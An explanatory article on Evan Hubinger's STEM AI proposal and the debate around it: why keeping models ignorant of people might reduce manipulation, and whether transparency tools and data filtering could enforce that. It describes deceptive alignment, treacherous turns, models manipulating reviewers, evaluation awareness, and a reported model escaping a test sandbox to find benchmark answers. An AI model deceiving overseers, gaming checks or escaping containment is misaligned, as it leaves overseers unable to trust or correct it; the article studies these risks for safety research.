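# STEM AI: Evan Hubinger's proposal for an AI trained only on science and mathematics

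## What is STEM AI, and why keep knowledge of people out of it?

STEM AI is a proposal for making a powerful AI system safe by limiting what it knows about. Its developers would train a model only on abstract problems from science, engineering and mathematics, and would inspect its internal workings to make sure it thinks about nothing else. The model might prove a hard theorem or work out how a protein folds, but it would have learned too little about people to be good at deceiving them. Evan Hubinger described the idea alongside ten others in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). He was then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. He published the comparison in May 2020 on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on those risks, and as a paper that December.

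The definition of STEM AI combines the restriction on training problems with a check using transparency tools, which are methods for inspecting what a model is representing or computing internally. Hubinger calls the permitted subject matter the model's "sandbox". This sandbox limits the subjects the model reasons about, whereas a sandbox in computer security is a sealed environment that keeps a program from touching anything outside it. A model on a machine with no network connection would still leave Hubinger's sandbox if it began to reason about the engineers who read its answers.

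Hubinger does not specify a dataset or model design, and mentions theorem proving, protein folding and nanotechnology only as examples of suitable work. His direct argument for the restriction is brief. He says that a system without complex models of human behavior could not trick people nearly as much as one that has them.

### The four criteria

Hubinger judged all eleven proposals by the same four criteria, two about safety and two about whether anyone would have reason to use the result.

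Outer alignment concerns whether people would like a model that did perfectly on its training objective, the score that training pushes it to improve. For a system trained to solve engineering problems, this depends on what a perfect problem-solver would do to reach a solution.

A model is inner aligned if it is trying to achieve the objective it was trained on. Training may not produce such a model, because it selects for behavior, and very different goals can lead to the same behavior on the training problems. The specific worry is that training will produce a mesa-optimizer, a model that itself searches for ways to reach some goal, which may differ from the training objective.

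A proposal is training competitive if a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use the training method without losing that lead. It is performance competitive if the finished system can do the jobs people want advanced AI for. Hubinger included both criteria because a safe proposal can still be pointless. Doing nothing, for example, carries no direct risk of catastrophe, but it doesn't change what would have happened anyway. A proposal also has to help, for instance by showing others how to build safe systems or by assisting with later safety research.

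Readers disputed these definitions in the comments under the forum version of *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. Rohin Shah, who summarized the post for an alignment research newsletter, objected to judging an objective by the model that performs best on it. Perfect performance can be strange in ways that may never matter, since the best strategy for almost any score is arguably to tamper with the scoring. Hubinger confirmed that outer alignment there means alignment "at optimum". Another commenter doubted that the two kinds of competitiveness were distinct, because more training always improves performance. The reply was that most training setups eventually level off. STEM AI shows why the distinction is useful. It might be inexpensive to train, but no amount of extra mathematics would teach it to negotiate a contract. Hubinger considered its narrow range of uses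 one of the proposal's biggest obstacles, and he doubted that it was outer aligned.

### Microscope AI, the nearest relative

Hubinger describes STEM AI as "in a similar vein" to microscope AI, the previous proposal on the list. In microscope AI, developers train a model to make predictions about a body of data and use transparency tools to verify that it is only predicting and not searching for ways to reach a goal. They then use the same tools to read out what the model has learned, and people act on that knowledge themselves.

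The idea comes from the circle of Chris Olah, who studies the internals of neural networks. Hubinger described Olah's thinking in November 2019 in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, using Google Translate as an example. Most people use Google Translate for its translations. Using it as a microscope would mean opening it up and studying everything it had learned about languages. Olah thought such systems were unlikely to compete with agents, which are systems that act in the world to pursue goals, but he had not entirely given up on the approach.

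Microscope AI avoids building agents, while STEM AI avoids modeling humans, and the two restrictions are independent. A microscope AI could learn from a vast record of human behavior and come to understand psychology very well, because it never acts on what it knows. A STEM AI may produce designs and solutions directly, and its definition allows it to be an agent, provided that it does not reason about people. A microscope AI is useless unless inspection tools can extract usable knowledge from it. For a STEM AI, the tools only need to detect reasoning about people, which is easier, though it is still hard to establish that a large network contains none.

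### Why a model of people might be dangerous

Hubinger points to the essay *Thoughts on Human Models* by Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) for the fuller case against modeling humans. Ramana Kumar was a research scientist at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and Scott Garrabrant was a research fellow at MIRI. A human model here is whatever a system has learned that lets it predict what people think, want, approve of or do. The essay gives the example of a highly accurate predictor of whether people would say yes or no to a described outcome.

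Most safety research of the time put human models at the center of the design. Human values are hard to write down, so researchers hoped that a system could learn them from what people say, do and approve of. Kumar and Garrabrant argued that a human model captures the procedures people use to judge whether they have got what they want, which differ from what they actually want on reflection. A system that optimizes hard for approval can then win it without delivering what anyone wanted. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its target once somebody optimizes for the measure.

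In their worked example, engineers have an AI that they hope is safe, and they want it to design mass transit for a new city. They first run it on invented data for a fake city, then on more outlandish fake cities to see how it handles unfamiliar cases. The designs look reasonable and come with metrics and supporting arguments. The engineers must then decide whether to go ahead with the real city.

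Kumar and Garrabrant think an important factor in whether to trust a system's work is whether the system has a model of the people checking it. If a system that designs transit networks knows about transit and little about its reviewers, a design that looks good to them is decent evidence of a good design. If it also knows what reviewers like, some of the design's appeal may come from that knowledge, and the reviewers have no independent way to tell. Kumar and Garrabrant describe this as losing an independent audit. Similarly, the more a student drills past papers, the more their test score reflects an ability to pass tests rather than knowledge of the material.

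As an invented example, suppose that 10% of a system's candidate designs are good, and that 90% of the good designs and 10% of the bad ones pass the audit. Out of 1,000 designs, 90 of the 100 good ones pass, and so do 90 of the 900 bad ones, so a design that passes has a 50% chance of being good. Now suppose the system has learned what reviewers look for, and 60% of its bad designs pass as a result. The same 90 good designs pass along with 540 bad ones, and the chance that a passed design is good falls to 90 in 630, or about 14%. The reviewers' approval is now much weaker evidence, because a good design is only one and a half times as likely to pass as a bad one, down from nine times.

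The illustration assumes that 10% of designs are good with or without human models, but a system that understands people may produce more good designs, since they are meant for human passengers. With these pass rates, 40% of its designs would have to be good before a passed design was again good half the time. The audit argument therefore shows that human models make approval weaker evidence, and that a system has to be a good deal better to make up for it. It does not show that human models always make the output worse.

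The effect also depends on who or what checks the work, which varies across STEM problems. A proof checker is a program that verifies every logical step of a formal proof, so knowledge of human taste won't help an AI get a bad proof accepted. The worry is strongest when the AI produces an engineering design that nobody can test before building it, because the check then relies more on human judgment.

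Kumar and Garrabrant concede that leaving out human models does not remove the difficulty. Engineers who find a flaw will reject the design, debug the system and run it again, and after enough rounds this process also favors designs that fool the audit. In the illustration, repeated debugging could raise the share of bad designs that pass above 10%, even though the system has learned nothing about its reviewers. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be weaker because engineers debug only occasionally, whereas a system with a human model can tune every output to the reviewer.

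### Bugs

A second argument is that even a team with a correct theory of safe AI might implement it wrongly, so Kumar and Garrabrant want every system close to the intended design to be safe as well. They expect a faulty system's behavior to depend on what it knows in ways its makers did not intend, and a mistake seems worse if it draws on knowledge of human preferences. They describe three ways this could happen.

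The system might pursue wrongly encoded values. If its makers meant to give it a bounded task and by mistake it optimizes something without limit, it is better for that something to be puzzle solving than anything close to what people care about. A simple case is an objective with its sign reversed. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) described a real example, on a harmless scale, a few months later. The researchers were using human judgments to train a language model to write text with positive sentiment, and a change to their code flipped the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced gibberish. But the same bug also flipped the sign of a penalty that kept the writing close to natural language, so the model wrote fluently while aiming for the most negative sentiment it could reach. The researchers called the result "maximally bad output". This was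 possible only because the training signal contained a measure of what people like. The same bug in a theorem prover would produce a system that avoids proving theorems.

Manipulation is the danger closest to Hubinger's own concern. A system that went wrong might try to break into secure computers, hide its activity or manipulate its overseers directly. A good psychological model of the people involved makes all of these easier, because it helps the system predict which mistakes they will make and which loopholes they will overlook. Kumar and Garrabrant add that only a small design change would turn a system with accurate models of humans into one that uses those models to manipulate people.

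If a system accurately encodes human values and cares about satisfying them, outsiders can also try to extort something from it by threatening what it values. They have less to threaten if the system is indifferent to people.

Kumar and Garrabrant's argument concerns only the very worst outcomes. They argue that these outcomes depend on information about people, and that a system without that information is less likely to cause them. They do not argue that a system without human models would have fewer bugs, or even fewer catastrophic ones.

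### Mind crime and unexpected agents

Two further concerns rest on a more speculative premise, that modeling human preferences makes a system more likely to simulate something human-like.

"Mind crime" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for moral harm done inside a computation. The best way to predict a person might be to build a model so detailed that it is itself a person, who could suffer and might be deleted once the prediction is finished. Arbital's *Mindcrime*, an article on a website where MIRI's founder Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote about AI alignment, points out that the model could be a person without being a faithful copy of anyone. There could also be more victims than people alive, since a system might consider many versions of each person. Nobody knows which computations would count as people, but a system that never models people at least avoids the most obvious way of causing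 such harm by accident.

The other concern is that a system built to predict agents may come to contain agents itself. People choose actions for their consequences, and a system trying to predict such a reasoner well can end up searching through possible reasoners, some of which might have aims of their own. Kumar and Garrabrant thought human modeling would raise this risk only slightly. Hubinger gave the risk more weight, and hoped that leaving out human models would make it easier to keep a STEM AI free of dangerous goals.

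Kumar and Garrabrant did not present any of these arguments as decisive. They also noted that even an abstract puzzle carries some information about whoever created it, which is a reason to inspect a STEM AI as well as restrict its training. They concluded that a project should decide early whether to model humans, and then either model them very well or avoid human models completely.

### The behaviorist genie

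Yudkowsky had proposed something similar before. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes an AI that carries out limited tasks for its users and understands material objects and technology, but models minds only in an approved, crude way. The name alludes to behaviorists such as the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who considered talk of people's inner mental lives unscientific. Yudkowsky hoped the restriction would prevent both mind crime and the manipulation of programmers, and make it harder for the AI to improve itself. It limits how the AI may model minds, while STEM AI limits which subjects the AI may think about at all. A later piece of Yudkowsky's fiction, *Corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan*, lists both ideas as separate design rules, "behaviorism" and "domaining". Under domaining, an AI working out how to build a molecular tool should not be reasoning about its operators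 at the same time.

Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who developed several of the amplification methods on Hubinger's list, wrote in a comment on the Arbital article that it would be shocking if people accepted such a large loss of usefulness for safety. He also doubted that the restriction made the problem much easier. If an AI is under control only until it starts thinking about people, he argued, that is a "super scary bug", a sign of something deeply wrong that will probably cause harm in another way. The argument from bugs is the natural reply. Kumar and Garrabrant want ignorance of people as a safety margin in case a sound design is implemented badly, not as a way to make a bad design safe.

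## Would a STEM AI be safe?

Hubinger thought that STEM AI probably fails on outer alignment but might still be safe. Both can be true because outer alignment concerns only the training objective and doesn't take inspection of the model into account. Inspection falls under inner alignment, and Hubinger hoped it would prevent the danger from arising.

### The best possible problem-solver

Hubinger's one-sentence argument about outer alignment is that, in the limit, the best STEM AIs would have "convergent instrumental goals" that put them at odds with humans. An instrumental goal is a means to another goal, and it is convergent if it is useful for very different final goals. A system that scores points for solving hard problems would score more with more computers and nothing after being switched off, but people own the computers and control the switch. The system wouldn't need to know about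 people at the start, since a perfect solver would have every reason to learn about anyone in its way.

In an Alignment Forum post, *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum*, Lukas Finnveden disputed the verdict. If a question has one correct answer, he argued, a model that always gives that answer can't work against anyone, because changing the answer to serve another purpose would make it wrong. Rohin Shah replied in the comments that this depends on the objective. If the objective is to do the best possible science, he said, the optimal system would take over the world to get more computing power, robots and laboratories. Finnveden agreed for some systems that act in the world and learn from rewards for the results of their actions (reinforcement learning), but he didn't think this applied to setups like AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures.

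A model's incentives depend on what its training rewards. Suppose a model gets a small penalty for one wrong answer, but that answer leads its trainers to send ten easy questions next. A model rewarded for its total score could learn to give the wrong answer to get the easy points. Finnveden argued that supervised training, which corrects each answer separately, would push the model away from the wrong answer every time. Shah thought this was probably true of the simplest kind of training, but added that an outer loop that tunes the training settings for better results could bring back the incentive to answer wrongly.

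Finnveden's argument works much better for STEM tasks that have one right answer, or nearly so, such as predicting a protein's structure, than for tasks that have many. A request for an enzyme that breaks down a plastic might have thousands of satisfactory answers, and a system could choose among them for reasons of its own without lowering its score. Finnveden recognized that when several answers score equally well, perfect performance doesn't determine what a model will do. The objective would then pass Hubinger's test only if every model that performs perfectly were harmless.

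Shah also had a more basic objection: defining perfect performance requires a list of the questions the model must answer perfectly, and nobody has that list for a system meant to solve new problems. This was in line with his earlier objection to judging an objective by the model that performs best on it. He also thought the definition confused alignment with harmlessness. If a system has no harmful action available, it is safe whatever it is trying to do, and calling it aligned misses the point. A STEM AI that designs things is not harmless in this way, because people will build what it designs.

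The complaint seems right in practice, since a verdict about the perfect STEM AI is weak evidence about any model that a laboratory could train. Hubinger didn't treat that verdict as fatal to the proposal. He wrote that STEM AI might still be aligned overall if the developers can prevent malign optimization in practice.

### Models that build models

The safety of a STEM AI therefore depends almost entirely on inner alignment. In an interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk, Hubinger used mazes to explain the difficulty. Developers reward a model for reaching the end of small mazes, where there is always a green arrow. A model that has learned to reach the end behaves the same in these mazes as one that has learned to reach the arrow. The two behave differently only when somebody puts the arrow in the middle of a larger maze.

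The worst case is deceptive alignment, an idea that Hubinger and four coauthors set out in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). In this case, a model whose goal is to reach the arrow knows that it is in training. It goes to the end of the maze so that training won't change its goal, then heads for arrows once nobody can correct it. This requires some understanding of the training process, which lies outside a STEM AI's sandbox, so a model that never considers anything outside the sandbox should be unable to deceive anyone in this way.

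Hubinger noted that this hope could fail, because a model that thinks only about its science problems can still create another model that thinks about other things.

Suppose a company wants an enzyme that breaks down a plastic at room temperature. An enzyme 300 amino acids long, with 20 choices at each position, has more than 10^390 possible sequences. The company's STEM AI can't check them all, so it writes a search program. The program contains a small neural network that proposes sequences, receives a score for each one and adjusts itself to score higher. Inspectors could now examine everything the STEM AI has been thinking about and find only chemistry, statistics and programming.

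The program proposes 10,000 designs each week. The laboratory can test only 100 of them, which a biochemist picks, and untested designs score zero. The program may therefore raise its average score fastest by learning what the biochemist tends to pick, such as sequences that resemble familiar enzymes. After some months, the program has a crude human model, although the STEM AI itself has never modeled biochemists. The human model will improve with more data, and the program is already using it to influence the biochemist's decisions.

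Inspecting the search program would reveal this if the developers had tools that worked on it. They could also forbid a STEM AI to write programs that learn, though much of computational science now relies on such programs. Neither measure helps if the learning happens inside the original network, which can develop its own learning procedure without writing a separate program.

Hubinger noted that every inner alignment scheme has trouble extending its safety guarantees to any further models that the trained model finds, and he called the problem "particularly pernicious" for STEM AI. He didn't explain why, but a likely reason is that a STEM AI's safety comes from its ignorance of people, so it couldn't notice if the models it built were learning about them. A system with good intentions toward people could at least try to build models that share those intentions.

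### Ruling out optimization, or making it myopic

Hubinger was unsure what to do about this but saw two options. Developers could try to prevent all mesa-optimization, as in microscope AI, or they could allow it and ensure that all of it is myopic, so that the model chooses each output by a fixed standard, without regard to later consequences.

To prevent mesa-optimization, developers would use transparency tools to look for internal search and halt if they found any. But much of science consists of searching for the best of many possibilities. When he discussed microscope AI, Hubinger doubted that anyone could cleanly separate modeling from optimizing. A model that can identify the best action for a given agent must, in effect, run an optimization. Finding the sequence that binds most tightly to a molecule is the same kind of problem. The developers of a STEM AI would need to permit searches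 over molecules while forbidding searches over ways to influence the world, and Hubinger offered no test for telling them apart. The tools would also have to detect optimization before the model became deceptive, because it could then start hiding it.

A myopic model could search for solutions, but it would consider only the present request. A myopic enzyme designer would submit its best design, even if a slightly worse one would get it more laboratory time next year. Myopia appealed to Hubinger because it may be easier to verify than honesty. A model that deceives its trainers benefits only later, so inspectors who confirm that it ignores later consequences have ruled out deception without having to detect it directly.

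But research takes many steps, and a useful system has to plan across them. Discussing a different proposal, Hubinger distinguished a model that is myopic about each step from one that plans freely within an episode, such as a single project, and ignores everything beyond it. He expected the per-episode kind to be much harder to verify, because it may be a less natural way for a model to behave. In a comment on Finnveden's post, Shah doubted that myopia would be enough by itself, because a STEM AI powerful enough to change the world's prospects would presumably need a fair amount of thinking time. A perfectly myopic model could also create a system that isn't myopic, since it might judge that the best immediate answer to a request is a search program that plans years ahead.

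Hubinger hoped that leaving out human models would make either condition easier to enforce, since a system that models agents is more likely to become an agent itself. He gave no evidence for the size of the effect.

Scientist AI, a proposal from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and collaborators, would keep knowledge of people and remove goals instead. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe a system that estimates how probable statements are, including statements about human behavior, and has no persistent goals that could drive a long-term plan. Training must never reward the system for the effects its predictions have on the world. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) proved that such training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, given assumptions about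 how training proceeds and how rare dangerous predictors are.

Bengio and colleagues also considered narrower systems, which STEM AI resembles. They thought that an agent with specialized training might be safe to operate if its limits made loss of control unlikely enough, but that some risk would remain, including the risk that narrow systems could collude.

### Garrabrant and Shah on oversight and scale

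Scott Garrabrant and Shah debated STEM AI in a conversation published in 2021. Garrabrant's main reason for avoiding human models had changed since the essay he wrote with Kumar, and now concerned what inspectors could distinguish in a model's thinking. He thought that with twenty years of real effort, people might learn to tell whether a model was thinking superintelligent thoughts about physics or thinking about humans. He saw no hope of telling whether a model was trying to manipulate people or modeling them for legitimate reasons. Inspectors of a STEM AI could treat any thought about people as a warning sign, but inspectors of a system that is supposed to understand people would have to judge the purpose of each such thought.

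Shah agreed that oversight gets harder when the intended behavior is close to manipulation, but he was much more optimistic about it. He preferred methods in which people guide how a system reasons as well as grading its answers. The main example was amplification, which repeatedly trains a model to match a human who answers questions with the model's help.

Shah initially thought that the task determines how much a system models people, so amplification could produce a physics system that knew little about them. Garrabrant replied that people who give feedback on reasoning reveal a good deal about themselves whatever the task is. Shah agreed and said he hadn't appreciated this before. He suggested that such feedback might give a physics system ten times as much information about humans, a figure he admitted to making up. The extra information would hardly matter for a sales system, which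 has to model people anyway.

Leaving out the feedback is also risky, because then nobody guides the reasoning. Training has to find a way of thinking about science through something like evolution, keeping whatever produces right answers, and Shah said the resulting process "could be wild". Garrabrant conceded that, described this way, leaving out the feedback might be the larger risk. He didn't claim to know which approach was safer. He thought the dangers were different in kind, had no plan he expected to work, and wanted researchers to keep both possibilities open.

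Shah mostly accepted the case for STEM AI if the system was only somewhat smarter than people. A treacherous turn, in which a system cooperates until it is strong enough not to, requires predicting people, and a STEM AI would be bad at that. But he found STEM AI much more frightening than amplification if the system was far above human level. If it had goals, it might want more resources, which would give it a reason to study the outside world. It could then learn about humans very quickly and turn on them. With amplification, developers could at least hope that they had made the system want to help.

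Shah's far-superhuman system is close to the perfect problem-solver that Hubinger considered when judging outer alignment, so safety depends heavily on how far short of that limit the developers stop. Neither man had a good idea of where the danger would begin. Garrabrant answered that he didn't want anyone to rely on STEM AI forever. He saw it as a way to reach technology that would make a safer approach possible, and he accepted that this postpones the problem of getting human values into AI.

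An audience member asked about a system that understood agents in general but knew nothing about humans, and that might attack whoever was running it without knowing they were people. Garrabrant found this scary too, though less so, and he worried that any very powerful reasoner might need to think about agents. Shah agreed that developers taking this path should probably exclude reasoning about agents as well. Decision theory and game theory are branches of mathematics, so this would mean leaving some mathematics out of a STEM AI's sandbox.

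Both men thought STEM AI was unlikely to succeed. Shah judged that amplification was more than a hundred times as likely to succeed overall, taking into account usefulness as well as risk.

### What transparency tools can show

Garrabrant's case requires inspectors to show that something is absent from a model, which is harder than showing that it is present. Researchers can record a network's internal activity on examples that involve some subject and examples that don't, then fit a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to tell the two sets apart. If the probe works on new examples, the network carries information about the subject. If it fails, the information may be missing, or the network may hold it in a form the probe can't detect.

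Some results on presence are encouraging. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a language model to do whatever it believed automated raters would score highly, then had four teams investigate it without telling them this. Three teams, which had access to the model's internals and training data, uncovered the objective. The fourth could only send the model questions and read its answers, and it failed. Inspectors of a STEM AI would be looking for something similar, since this objective also concerned the preferences of the model's graders.

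Finding one planted objective doesn't show how much the same tools miss. One method in that experiment was the sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activity into many separate features that people can try to label. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), a Google DeepMind team that included Shah, tested the method on recognizing harmful requests. An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar kinds of data, where probes built from a small number of the autoencoder's features did distinctly worse. But a linear probe needs labeled examples of what it is meant to detect, and nobody would have examples of a model of humans that a STEM AI had developed on its own.

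Even a perfect detector would give a limited guarantee. If inspectors check a STEM AI's reasoning on 10,000 randomly chosen problems and find no thoughts about people, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000, which still allows about 300 cases in the next million problems. The calculation also assumes that the model reasons the same way when nobody is checking. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that current AI systems can detect when they are being evaluated and adjust their behavior. Those systems learned from human writing, and a STEM AI might be unable to detect evaluation. But its inspectors couldn't assume this, because they would still be trying to confirm that the model is ignorant of people.

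## Can a model learn science without learning about people?

The safety case for STEM AI assumes that an AI can become good at science without learning to model people. If learning science itself teaches an AI to model people, transparency tools won't make the proposal work, because inspectors would have to reject every capable AI they examined.

### What problems reveal about their authors

Mathematics exercises can reveal something about the people who wrote them, even when they don't mention anyone. For example, there are 441 equations of the form x² + bx + c = 0 in which b and c are whole numbers from −10 to 10, and only 76 of them (about 17%) have whole-number solutions. The proportion is much higher in a typical textbook, because teachers want students to practice the method without getting stuck on the arithmetic. A model trained on textbook exercises could therefore save effort by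 trying whole numbers first, and it would then have learned something about the people who set the exercises.

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant expected more of this leakage when someone designs an abstract puzzle to represent a problem about people. Suppose a university turns its exam timetable into a puzzle about coloring dots. Each dot is an exam, a line joins two exams if any student takes both, and joined dots must have different colors. The pattern of lines still records which courses students combine, even though the puzzle contains no names or subjects.

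A commenter in a later forum thread about confining AI systems thought the format and range of STEM problems would probably reveal something about human technology and psychology. The commenter still considered a STEM AI much more secure than a system with full information about people.

Engineering data is especially revealing about human bodies. A model could use the height of doors, the pitch of alarms and the doses of medicines to work out roughly how large its designers are and what they can hear. But the main dangers of human models come from predicting what people think, want and approve of, and a model could learn little about that from the height of a door. It may learn much more from the scores it receives in training. If engineers grade its designs by eye, the scores reflect the engineers' tastes, whereas scores from a physics simulator mostly reflect physics.

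One way to reduce what a model learns about people is to train it on less material made by them. Kumar and Garrabrant thought that an AI trained in a virtual environment generated by a program would be much less likely to develop models of humans than one trained on human text and video. In his 2021 conversation with Shah, Garrabrant gave the example of Go, which a program can learn by playing against itself. He thought something similar might work for parts of mathematics, and perhaps for physics if researchers could turn questions such as how to build a quantum computer into mathematical ones. He didn't know how to get from there to a technology like reliable brain scanning.

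### Measuring how much a model knows about people

Shah argued for rating how much a system models humans on a scale from 0 to 10, rather than asking only whether it does. He thought a system's place on the scale depends mainly on its task. Proving theorems about prime numbers would be near the bottom. Designing a city's transit system would be much higher, since Kumar and Garrabrant found it hard to see how anyone could specify that task without modeling the passengers. Both tasks count as STEM, so the label is a poor guide to how much a system will learn about people.

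Garrabrant wanted inspectors to check for something like mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The formula is I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X) is the uncertainty about X and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty left once Y is known. Suppose X is a reviewer's decision on a design, with approval and rejection equally likely, so that H(X) is 1 bit. If Y is a model's internal state and predicts either decision correctly 90% of the time, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the model holds about 0.53 bits of information about the decision.

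A model can predict a reviewer's decisions without having learned how the reviewer thinks. If reviewers approve bridges that stand up and reject those that fall down, a model that has learned only about bridges will predict their decisions well. An audience member made a similar objection and suggested counting only the information about people that remains after accounting for physics and other background facts.

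Garrabrant agreed that mutual information was not the right test in itself. He thought the right concept might be something like "logical mutual information", which nobody had yet defined. Ordinary mutual information does not account for the work needed to extract a fact. By that measure, a model that stores thousands of graded designs already has information about the graders' tastes, even if it has never inferred them.

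### Does good science need a human perspective?

A commenter on Hubinger's overview conjectured that useful or interesting STEM work requires a human perspective. If so, a STEM AI would have to model humans to be good at science, which would defeat its purpose. Hubinger answered the same commenter's questions about four other proposals but didn't respond to this conjecture.

Deciding which problems are worth solving requires a human perspective, but a STEM AI's operators could make that decision. The conjecture undermines the proposal only if solving those problems also requires models of humans. AlphaFold is a counterexample to the strictest version of the conjecture, and Shah cited it as evidence that some superhuman STEM work is possible without such models.

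Shah was more doubtful about general scientific reasoning. He expected that an AI would usually learn it from humans, because that would be much easier than discovering it through something like evolution. Kumar and Garrabrant had raised a related difficulty in *Thoughts on Human Models*. Developers may want an AI to reproduce certain aspects of human thinking because they work well, but these may carry a lot of information about human preferences that is hard to separate out. An example might be a mathematician's sense of which lemma is worth proving, which helps in finding proofs but is also partly a taste formed by what other mathematicians admire.

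Vague requests are another problem. An engineer who asks for a lighter battery also wants one that doesn't leak poison or catch fire in a pocket, and a colleague would know this without being told. At the time, Kumar and Garrabrant saw no way to automatically turn a loosely described task into a correct specification without modeling humans. The operators of a STEM AI would have to write out every requirement, and they would sometimes forget one.

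The conjecture therefore fails for narrow problems with precise answers, but is plausible for a system meant to do the whole job of a scientist.

Garrabrant and Shah also wanted to keep reasoning about agents in general out of a STEM AI, which may be harder than excluding reasoning about humans. Cryptographers, for example, prove that a code is secure against an opponent who intercepts messages, may choose some of them, and tries to learn what the others contain. A model trained on such proofs would practice reasoning about an intelligent opponent, and it could apply the same reasoning to whoever controls its computer.

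Developers could leave out cryptography, but that wouldn't address Garrabrant's worry that any very powerful reasoner might need to think about agents. Any system that solves hard problems has to decide which ideas to pursue, which is already a little like being an agent. He hoped a system might be able to manage its own effort without thinking about itself, but wasn't sure this would be enough. He said many plans for safe AI would be in trouble if some parts of agency turned out to be unavoidable.

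### Removing a subject from the training data

Experiments with filtered training data provide some evidence about how well developers can keep a model ignorant of a subject. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained language models from scratch after removing text related to biological threats. They flagged any training document that contained at least two technical terms from a list drawn from 24,453 documents on the subject. Their stricter filter deleted every flagged document, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training set. A milder version used a second model during the final stage of training to keep flagged documents that it judged harmless.

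Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and was trained on 550 billion tokens (pieces of text). The researchers tested the models on biology questions that can serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. In the harder version, the models had to evaluate each possible answer without being shown the others. The filtered models scored at about chance, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

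The ignorance also lasted when O'Brien and colleagues trained the models on about 305 million tokens of the missing biology, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models whose safeguards had been added afterwards. This is encouraging for STEM AI, which also relies on keeping knowledge out of a model rather than training the model to withhold it.

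But human behavior is a much broader subject than biological threats. O'Brien and colleagues suspected that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of the training documents. It seems to work less well for tendencies such as writing toxic text. In two other projects, models trained without harmful text were sometimes easier to attack than unfiltered ones. Some knowledge of people is precise, such as the name of a laboratory's director, but a model could pick up imprecise knowledge, such as that people like to have their opinions confirmed, almost anywhere.

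The developers of a STEM AI would train it only on science problems, so they wouldn't have to filter every document about people out of a web dataset. This advantage would be weaker if they also used research papers, because people write papers partly to convince other people, and the model would see thousands of examples of how they do it.

A shortage of good training data also helped keep the filtered models from learning the missing biology. O'Brien and colleagues argued that such data could be expensive to collect, and noted that the dataset they used, together with related datasets and tests, had cost more than $200,000 to make. Text about people is free and practically unlimited, so anyone who obtained a STEM AI and wanted to teach it about people could start with a newspaper archive.

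### Learning after training

A model can also learn about a subject from the material it receives while working. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions with the help of another AI model, and gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer to each one. The models did well, even though they had not learned the biology beforehand. A STEM AI could learn about its reviewers in the same way, from a laboratory log that records which designs they turned down and why.

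Circuit breaking, which trains a model so that text on a chosen subject scrambles its internal processing, made the models worse at using such passages. No defense worked when the researchers both retrained a model on the missing biology and gave it the passage. Circuit breaking would also be awkward for a STEM AI, because the developers would have to run text about people through the model to stop it from thinking about them.

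Another approach would be to train the model on false information about people. O'Brien and colleagues tried this with biology, using an AI model to write false versions of the 24,453 documents that had supplied their list of terms. Training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' test scores. The researchers suspected that even incorrect text about biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit patterns in the questions. Always choosing the longest of the four answers gave a score of 46% on the original test, compared with 25% for guessing. The researchers had removed many questions with such shortcuts, but apparently not all. Testing whether a STEM AI is ignorant of people would involve the same difficulty, since a good score might come from the wording of the questions.

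### A skill that survived

Removing material about hacking had a smaller effect on a much larger model. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and planned to let anyone download it. According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), the company had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained without these cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model solved 81%. The cuts doubled the failure rate, but the released model kept about five-sixths of the improvement over its predecessor, K3, which had solved 33.3%.

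A likely explanation is that exploiting a flaw mostly requires understanding how programs work, and K3.1 Pro is a strong programmer. Moonshot also built it by training K3 further, so leaving material out of the later training couldn't remove what K3 had already learned. The result is weaker evidence than *Deep Ignorance*, which trained its models from scratch, about whether leaving out data keeps a model ignorant. It does suggest that a model can recover much of a skill from a related subject that its developers left in the training data.

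How much a STEM AI could learn about people depends on how closely the sciences it is trained on relate to human behavior. Number theory and most of chemistry are probably only distantly related to it. Neuroscience, medicine and the study of animal behavior are much closer, and a model that mastered them might work out a good deal about people from first principles. A developer who wanted a model ignorant of people would have to leave out some sciences as well as everything outside science.

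Constantin also reported that K3 had escaped from a test sandbox to find a benchmark's answers online. A STEM AI that could do this could also look up whatever its developers had left out about people. Limiting its subject matter would therefore work best alongside ordinary limits on its network access.

### Traits hidden in numbers

Developers who run short of science problems might ask an existing language model to write more. That model was probably trained on human text, and some of its traits could pass to the STEM AI even if the problems never mention people. Cloud and colleagues reported this kind of effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning.

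In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied when subliminal learning happens. In one experiment, they told a "teacher" model to love wolves and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They threw out any reply that contained anything else, then trained a "student" model on 10,000 of the remaining lists. Before this training, the student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its replies to test questions such as what its favorite animal was. Afterwards, it did so in up to 50.4% of them.

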